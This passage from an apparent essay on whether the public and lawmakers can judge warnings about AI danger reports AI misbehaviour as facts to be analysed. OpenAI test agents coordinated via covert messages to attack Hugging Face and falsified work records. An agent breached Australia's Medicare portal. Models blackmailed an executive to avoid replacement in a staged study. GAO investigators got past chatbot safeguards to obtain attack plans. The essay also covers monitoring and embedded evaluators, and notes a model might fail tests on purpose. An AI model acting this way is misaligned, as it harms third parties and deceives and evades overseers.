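
The public could therefore see what officials were doing but had little way to judge whether the alarm was justified. Officials do not seem to have said in advance what would show that it was mistaken, such as a summer and autumn without a single new case. Those months passed quietly, but the vaccinations went on until an unexpected side effect stopped them.

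Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. The financial cost supports their view, since $137 million is trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. But a false alarm also reduces the trust officials will need for the next warning, and they cannot restore that trust by a vote, as they can with funding.

### A level above the emergency

WHO's member states have since amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares emergencies. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and add a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert, above the older declaration (MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025)). The conditions for declaring a pandemic emergency include the threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems.

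The second condition deals with the main fault of 2009, because a virus that spreads everywhere without overwhelming hospitals would not qualify. The new name is also much harder to mistake for a routine notice. Because a threat is enough, WHO does not have to wait until hospitals are full.

The declaration still requires little of governments. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, notes that the amendments give WHO no new powers, though they should help countries cooperate on access to vaccines, treatments and tests. She sees putting the changes into practice as the real challenge. A higher level would not have helped on 22 January 2020, because the committee could not agree even on the lower one.

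### Trust and compliance

The link between trust in government and compliance with COVID-19 rules does not show that trust caused people to comply. High-trust countries also tend to be richer and better governed, and a government that handles an epidemic well may earn trust by doing so.

Trust in government can make people less careful. *Satisfaction With Governmental Risk Communication Both Increases and Decreases COVID-19 Mitigation Behaviours* reports both effects in April 2021 data from Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. A plausible explanation is that people who think their government is doing well are more willing to follow its advice but also feel safer.

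Britain's experience suggests that clear instructions matter. On 22 March 2020, when staying at home was still advice, London's mayor complained that people found the messages unclear or were ignoring them (BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*). The next evening, 27 million people watched the prime minister tell them to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the slogan "Stay at Home" was very effective at getting people to comply. It was also so simple that it discouraged some people from seeking medical help.

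Later rules were harder to follow. The inquiry found that confusion between advice and law undermined trust and compliance, and that reports of ministers and advisers breaking the rules damaged public confidence. Ministers kept saying they were "following the science", which gave the false impression that scientists alone were making the decisions and hid the choices ministers were making about schools, jobs and loneliness.

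None of the four governments had a strategy for ending the first lockdown when it began. People accepted the lockdown as an emergency measure in March without being told what would end it, so their agreement was a weak basis for the restrictions of the next two years. The inquiry now recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use.

### Preparing and imposing

At least in hindsight, the committee member who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine in 1976 had the better idea. Producing the vaccine cost money but let officials decide later whether to use it, whereas injecting it irreversibly exposed 45 million people to a small risk. If officials had stored it, influenza might have spread faster than nurses could give the injections. They could have reduced that risk by training staff and setting up clinics over the summer, and then waited for a second outbreak before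 vaccinating anyone.

Governments could treat AI similarly. They could rehearse a shutdown, place evaluators inside companies and draft the legal orders before most people are worried, because these steps burden the public little if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. A halt to all frontier training is more like the injections. It needs stronger evidence and wider agreement, and the government should announce at the start which findings would end it.

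But a pandemic eventually becomes obvious to everyone. By late March 2020, nobody needed to trust an epidemic model to know that people were dying. A dangerous AI system might give no such sign before it does serious harm, and until then the public would have only test results to judge the danger by.

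## Have AI incidents and demonstrations changed what the public and lawmakers believe?

Some people expect AI to give the public a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to take a larger danger seriously. The best candidate so far came in July 2026, when agents (AI models that work through many-step tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Two members of Congress introduced a shutdown bill within days, but poll results barely changed.

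### Does a warning shot need a prepared public?

Some people hope that AI will cause small disasters before a large one, and that the public will notice and governments will act. Critics reply that the cause of a disaster may not be obvious. If an AI disabled a dozen hospitals, the first reports might blame a power cut at one and a faulty software update at another. By the time investigators traced the failures to AI, many people would have accepted another explanation and stopped following the story.

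People who agree that AI caused an event can still draw opposite conclusions from it. A warning shot does limited harm by definition, so some people see it as a narrow escape while others take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny because the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats. An incident may even increase demand for AI, since buying AI cyberdefence is the obvious response to an AI cyberattack.

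The critics seem mostly right. By the time scientists reported the ozone hole, Americans had been hearing about CFCs and skin cancer for ten years, and Congress had already authorised regulation. In February 2020, by contrast, most people had heard about the new virus in China but did not expect it to affect them. Still, not everyone needs to be prepared, because officials who understand an event at once and have a measure ready can act before most people have formed a view.

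### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found a way to leave messages for one another. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face.

On 26 August OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation, and two independent research firms published their own reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some information.

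Hugging Face's records had already shown that the attack happened. The evaluator METR could say more about why, because its investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task.

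Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the scoring system would check the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to falsify that record. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to have AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable" read much of it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. The investigation did not cover a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure.

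Hundreds of AI agents cooperated in attacking a real company to get better marks. The attack doesn't fit easily into the familiar story of malicious AI, but it shows that agents can do damage without malice and coordinate without anyone telling them to.

Lawmakers responded before most of this was known. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the Lieu–Moran bill of 23 July as a response to the incident. The bill came more than a month before METR reported, so its sponsors were responding to the break-in itself and could not have known much about the agents' motives. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

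### Three months of silence in Australia

An earlier incident had no such effect, because hardly anyone knew about it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

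The delay in making the breach public matters more than the damage it did. If the breach had become public in June, the Hugging Face attack would have been the second known case in two months of an OpenAI agent getting into someone else's systems, and it would have been much harder to dismiss as a freak event.

A disclosure lag also uses up the time available to respond. The earlier inequality, R + D < T, starts the clock when experts recognise a danger. If those experts all work for one company, the public's recognition lag cannot begin until the company tells someone. Call that delay L, and the condition becomes

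L + R + D < T

In the best case in the earlier table, R and D came to four months, quick enough even if harm came after six. A disclosure lag of three months brings the total to seven, which is too late. (Part of the Medicare delay may have passed before OpenAI itself noticed the breach, in which case better monitoring would have helped more than a duty to report.)

### Staged demonstrations

Researchers can build a situation in which a model might misbehave and show the public what it does, without waiting for an incident. A well-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two leading models of the time, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

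Sceptics say the model's behaviour was predictable. The researchers left the compromising email where the model would find it and gave it few other ways to avoid replacement. Sceptics argue that the model, trained on a great deal of fiction, then completed the obvious plot. They attribute the result to the scenario and consider it very weak evidence about the model itself.

The same research provides some evidence that the model was not merely playing along with a story. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real, it resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and about 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If it had been playing along, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it judged to be tests. The comparison is not conclusive, because whatever led the model to conclude that the scenario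 was real could also have made blackmail more likely.

Even if sceptics are right that a model is acting out a story, its actions can still do harm, such as deleting a hospital's records. To test claims that a result was expected, researchers could ask prominent sceptics beforehand what they think the model will do and what result would change their minds, then publish the answers with the results. This would make it harder for sceptics to call a result unsurprising after predicting the opposite, or for researchers to present a result as shocking when everyone had predicted it.

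The sceptics' best argument is that a scenario designed to elicit blackmail from a model can't show how often the model would attempt it in ordinary use. Demonstrations are therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it is likely to do.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss, because nobody scripted it and the victim was real. The objection that it was only a test with the safeguards off is partly fair, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and an ordinary assistant might never do the same. But that doesn't explain why hundreds of them attacked a company they knew was not part of the task.

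### What Americans told pollsters

In Quinnipiac University polling, Americans' views of AI's effect on their daily lives worsened in the year before the summer's incidents and then changed little. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. Asking the same question just before and just after the summer would have been a clearer test of whether it changed people's beliefs, but these polls come closest.

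The polling company YouGov has a longer series on extinction, with results taken from YouGov (2023) and, for late 2024, from MarketingProfs. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) each report one other poll that asked whether AI was likely to wipe out humanity. The table shortens the wording of the questions.

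| Source | Date | Sample | Question | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| MarketingProfs | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Bloomberg | Published 30 March 2026 | Adults | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% |
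| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

June's 27% and September's 73% don't show that fear of extinction grew over the summer, because the two polls used different questions. The June figure is the share of people who thought extinction was likely, while the September figure is the share who were concerned that it was possible. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could honestly answer "unlikely" to the first question and "very concerned" to the second. Results also differed between the two polls about likelihood, with 53% in the earlier one and 27% in the later one.

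Other polls reported in September also found widespread fear of AI. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. These polls cannot isolate the effect of the break-in, because other alarming news came between it and the polls. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Within days, another safety researcher publicly estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

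The change is clearer among liberals, though over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are now concerned about this, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This looks uncomfortably like the early stage of the split over climate change, although here only liberals' level of concern has changed much.

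Most American opinion about AI depends less on events than these headlines suggest. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five recent surveys it compared. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Middle answers may explain why a Bentley University and Gallup survey, reported by Semafor, found that only about four in ten Americans think AI does more harm than good, well below Quinnipiac's figure.

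Even after the break-in, 52% of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. So a general halt as an emergency measure would start with support from less than a third of the public, even when people were unusually alarmed.

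### A statistic without a source

People who debate how to campaign on AI sometimes claim that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, found that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If true, this would suggest that years of warnings had backfired.

The claim does not appear in the Seismic Foundation's announcement of its survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). The only 67% figure in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Seismic staff and others, even cites the survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60%.

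Seismic's survey could not have shown a two-year fall on its own, because its fieldwork took place only in June 2025. The 36% figure matches YouGov's result from late 2024, but YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race, whereas Seismic surveyed five countries. If the fall comes from combining different surveys, it is meaningless. The reported fall is not reliable evidence without the original questions.

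### Which messages move people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. In all three experiments, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

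People who are concerned about AI don't always act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message three or four times on average.

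Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The paper suggests three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. But it acknowledges having no direct evidence for any of these in the case of AI.

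The method can rank the messages but can't show how well any of them works, because the study had no comparison group that saw no message. The extinction messages might have influenced people substantially, though less than the others did, or none of the 18 might have influenced anyone. Participants were also judging what would make them act, which people often get wrong.

In a British trial from March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a research group, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative to one another and are not percentages of people who acted. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted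 action.

The two studies had different results for messages about jobs, but in both, messages about extinction did a poor job of getting people to act. Both studies came before the Hugging Face break-in. In 2025, AI agents escaping control was an abstract idea to most people, and now there is a real example. The experiments are worth repeating with the break-in as one of the messages, though an attack on a company most people have never heard of may still seem remote.

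Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should lead with everyday harms. Outrage over a chatbot's part in a suicide, for instance, could lead to independent audits and safety tests that also catch more catastrophic dangers. They admit that it could just as easily lead to nothing more than an age limit for chatbots. A parent who supports safety tests to protect children also has not agreed to an emergency halt in training over a cyberattack risk, and may feel misled on learning that the halt was the real aim. The most mobilising message can make AI matter more to voters, but someone still has to explain the danger that an emergency measure is meant to address.

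### Attention and legislation

Before the summer, far more voters believed AI was dangerous than considered it a priority. In the poll Jain reports, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not name it. They may have felt that nothing could be done, or have given the pollster an opinion they hardly held at other times.

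Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed got people's attention in September, but it is unclear whether that attention lasted. SmarterArticles describes people who read that AI might kill everyone and then, perhaps within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. Nobody seems to have repeated the question about voters' top two issues since then. Asking it again would be a better way to measure the summer's effect than another poll on extinction.

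Lawmakers reacted more quickly, and they had little need to wait for opinion to change. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American adults, conducted between February and March, before the break-in, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The break-in gave Lieu and Moran an occasion to act on that demand, and other proposals followed in the autumn. But if few voters rank AI among their main concerns, legislators who let those bills die will probably lose few votes over it.

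## How can someone without expertise check a claim that an AI is dangerous?

People who cannot weigh the evidence for a danger can still weigh up the experts who report it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He found five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
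2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what qualified judges think of their competence, as shown by credentials, for example
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, proposed a similar test for citizens in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She wanted them to judge scientists' expertise, trusting active researchers in the field more than scientists from other fields, and their honesty, which conflicts of interest and past deceptions put in doubt. Citizens should also check whether the experts behave responsibly, by sharing data and answering objections instead of repeating refuted claims, and whether qualified experts have reached a consensus. Anderson's main example was climate change, and she thought ordinary people with web access could apply the test to it.

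### A disagreement between Anthropic and METR

AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time before serious harm, so the size of the speedup is one of the most important facts about the danger. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

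The evaluator METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so a reader without expertise has to decide which of the two to trust on that point.

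Goldman's first test, comparing arguments, is only partly useful to a novice. In a companion report, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). This openness about uncertainty counts in METR's favour. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell whether the conclusion follows from that evidence.

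Counting supporters helps even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the estimate, and Kornbluh repeats it in a list of alarming news, but both got it from METR, so a reader who counts all three is counting one investigation three times. Goldman pointed out that the agreement of a guru's followers is no extra evidence if they would have agreed whatever he said. Mowshowitz does not defer to METR in that way, but he has not seen the redacted evidence either.

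Credentials are little better, because nobody licenses people to assess frontier models, and the people best able to vouch for an assessor often know the assessor or the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, shows how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state agency that receives reports of AI incidents, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves make fully independent experts hard to find, though they don't show that anyone is biased.

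Looking at who has an interest in the result doesn't settle whom to believe, because both Anthropic and METR have one. Anthropic gains customers and investors if its models seem to be improving quickly, and avoids trouble if they seem to be below a threshold, so one can find a motive for almost any number it might publish. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models) and cannot do this work without access to the models.

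Track records are the most promising of Goldman's five sources of evidence. In his example, a person who knows no astronomy can still check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by seeing whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked the same way, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would mean waiting for the harm that the warnings are meant to prevent.

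Anderson's criteria give mixed results too. Anthropic behaved responsibly in letting a critic read its private report and publish a disagreement, but it also withheld most of the important data, which would normally count against a scientist. The experts quoted earlier have not reached a consensus either. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from below that of an asteroid strike to 10% or more.

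Anthropic and METR do agree that AI has sped up Anthropic's research considerably and that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either's word alone. A non-expert could reasonably accept both points and suspend judgement on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

### How much each check leaves to trust

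The alternative to judging experts is to find a check that requires less trust in them.

| Check | What a citizen still has to trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company's statement | The company, for everything | Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Its published test report | That it ran the right tests and reported them fairly | Anthropic's February 2026 risk report |
| An outside evaluator's verdict | The evaluator's judgement, and that the company showed it everything relevant | METR on the early warning threshold |
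| Published underlying evidence | That the evidence is genuine and nothing important is missing | Much of METR's Hugging Face report |
| Replication by rivals or academics | That they do not share a mistake or a motive | Tests of models already on sale |
| A test that an official or citizen can witness | That the test resembles the real danger | The government's covert test of four chatbots |

Publishing a report at least lets other people look for faults in it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey of Anthropic staff behind this argument was too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

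A non-expert who read only the February report would have reached a true belief from poor evidence. That did no harm this time, but the same survey could have been just as reassuring about a dangerous model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who sees only the finished model can miss most of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually test. A model may do its worst damage inside the company developing it. Whether it can depends partly on how staff monitor it, and testing the model alone won't show that.

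Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

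These October terms are stricter on Anthropic than the terms of METR's November assessment, which began in August and let the company redact any non-public information. It is therefore too early to judge the October terms by what the public did not learn from the November assessment.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Four organisations each have an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

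| Evaluator | Company | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people; tools similar to those of the company's own risk staff |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own alignment tests |
| METR and Goodfire | OpenAI | Separate pilots, each with an agreed scope |

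NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary and OpenAI chose credible partners.

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

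Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the scope. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. The dispute shows why that right is useful. If Apollo had been unable to speak, the public might have taken a report that found no problems in one part of one model as a verdict on all of OpenAI's models.

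Some critics think no evaluator that a company invites in can be a real check on it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to Anthropic comparing METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also accepts tokens worth money and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

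METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR admitted that any of the four companies could have dropped out without the public being told. It also admitted that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main finding.

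Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but the suggestion that METR is too close to the company to criticise it is harder to accept. METR has since told the public that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold and that it redacted most of the best evidence. Gyges was also writing a month before Anthropic published the terms of access.

The objection is strongest when the audience is a rival or a sceptical public. Suppose Anthropic asked OpenAI, or a Chinese developer, to slow down because METR had found that research was accelerating dangerously. The rival would want to see the evidence, but Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it is withholding evidence from the companies that most need convincing. A citizen who distrusts the whole industry also has reason to doubt the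 evaluator, since the company chose it and can end the arrangement.

Having someone else choose the evaluator would answer part of this objection. Kornbluh explains that the SAFE AI Act would have the government assign testers to models, and Newsom's plan would keep state-licensed auditors in the largest companies at all times. A rival might still want to see the evidence, but it could no longer object that its competitor had chosen the evaluator.

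### Publishing the evidence

Cotra finds companies' claims about loss of control too vague to verify, and adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Financial auditors, by contrast, have settled rules to apply and definite figures to check.

A company's claim that its models are "well aligned" is too vague to check. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check a more specific claim, such as "In the past month our monitors covered 98% of agents' work and found four attempts to get around a restriction." (Both examples are invented.) But nobody has a settled method for working out from four attempts how likely a model is to seize control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

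Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists than like auditors. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence in whatever ways they can think of, and publish as much of it as possible. Cotra expects three benefits:

- **Companies would learn from each other.** Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn from what others publish. At present those documents rarely contain enough detail for a rival to copy a safety method and see whether it works.
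- **Outside scientists could take part.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff do from going faster, so they would probably favour different trade-offs between safety and speed.
- **People could judge the evaluators.** An evaluator who publishes only a verdict might have done excellent work or hardly any. One who has to show methods and evidence is easier to catch out, and a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

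The last of these matters most to a non-expert. Most citizens won't read the evidence, but they benefit if people who dislike each other can all read it. If METR's evidence had an obvious flaw, a critic such as Gyges would have good reason to point it out, so the absence of such a complaint would be some evidence that there isn't one. This check resembles Goldman's test of how well experts answer each other, and it works only if critics can see the evidence.

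Cotra admits perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts investigators gave to the AI agents helping them. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as Cotra can. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR could not have said the same about readers of its assessment of Anthropic. This is partly because a company can describe a break-in without revealing how it trains its models, while evidence about how fast its research is going is close to a trade secret. Evidence transparency will therefore be hardest to achieve for recursive self-improvement, the danger that California and the SAFE AI Act would address with caps.

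### Repeating a test and watching one

When other testers replicate a result, people do not have to trust the original testers. A rival has the strongest motive to find a flaw in a company's result, so a rival's confirmation is good evidence. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, as does access.

Using Anthropic's version of a public index of AI abilities, METR found scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With every developer's models included, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. A non-expert can't tell which explanation is right, but can at least learn that the claim of "twice as fast" depends on whose models are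 counted.

Rivals and academics can repeat tests only on models that the developer lets them use. Rivals may also share the developer's motives, for instance if they all want to avoid regulation.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test for which it needed no permission. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for the kind of help an attacker would want. Two of the chatbots produced information for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. All four had safeguards that responded to the requests, but the investigators got past them. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the investigators then checked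 with experts and by other means that the plans were feasible.

Most people can understand this test without help. They know what a chatbot is, they can see why the result matters, and they can tell that four refusals would have been reassuring. Neither the companies nor their chosen evaluators controlled the test, and a member of Congress could have sat beside the investigators and watched.

But watching would not have told the member whether a plan would work, so GAO consulted experts. GAO also notes that the information was not new, but that the chatbots combined it in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring how much the chatbots helped would require comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only a search engine, as in the biology trials described earlier. The results came out on 18 November, about half a year after the test, so they may be a poor guide to the models now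 on sale. A test like this can show only what outsiders can get from a public product, so it cannot detect research speeding up inside a company.

Officials could witness a test of an unreleased model if its developer let them in. In the invented hospital case, an evaluator reports that the model broke into 12 of 20 replica networks, or 60%. A health official who knows nothing about hacking could pick five networks at random and watch the model try again. If its true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes in five independent attempts is

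C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of five. Adding up the cases of three, four and five successes gives the following:

| True success rate | Chance the official sees three or more break-ins | Chance the official sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as reported | 68% | 1% |
| 10%, if the evaluator exaggerated | 1% | 59% |

Three break-ins would therefore be strong evidence for the evaluator's claim, and no break-ins would be strong evidence against it. The official would still need to know that the replicas resembled real hospitals and that the model tested was the one the claim was about. The method is also better at confirming danger than safety, because a model that fails five times may be failing on purpose after recognising the test.

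### What the law makes public

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle severe risks. *Trust but Verify* describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

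Under the law, information about incidents goes mostly to officials. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

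The public cannot obtain these reports, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

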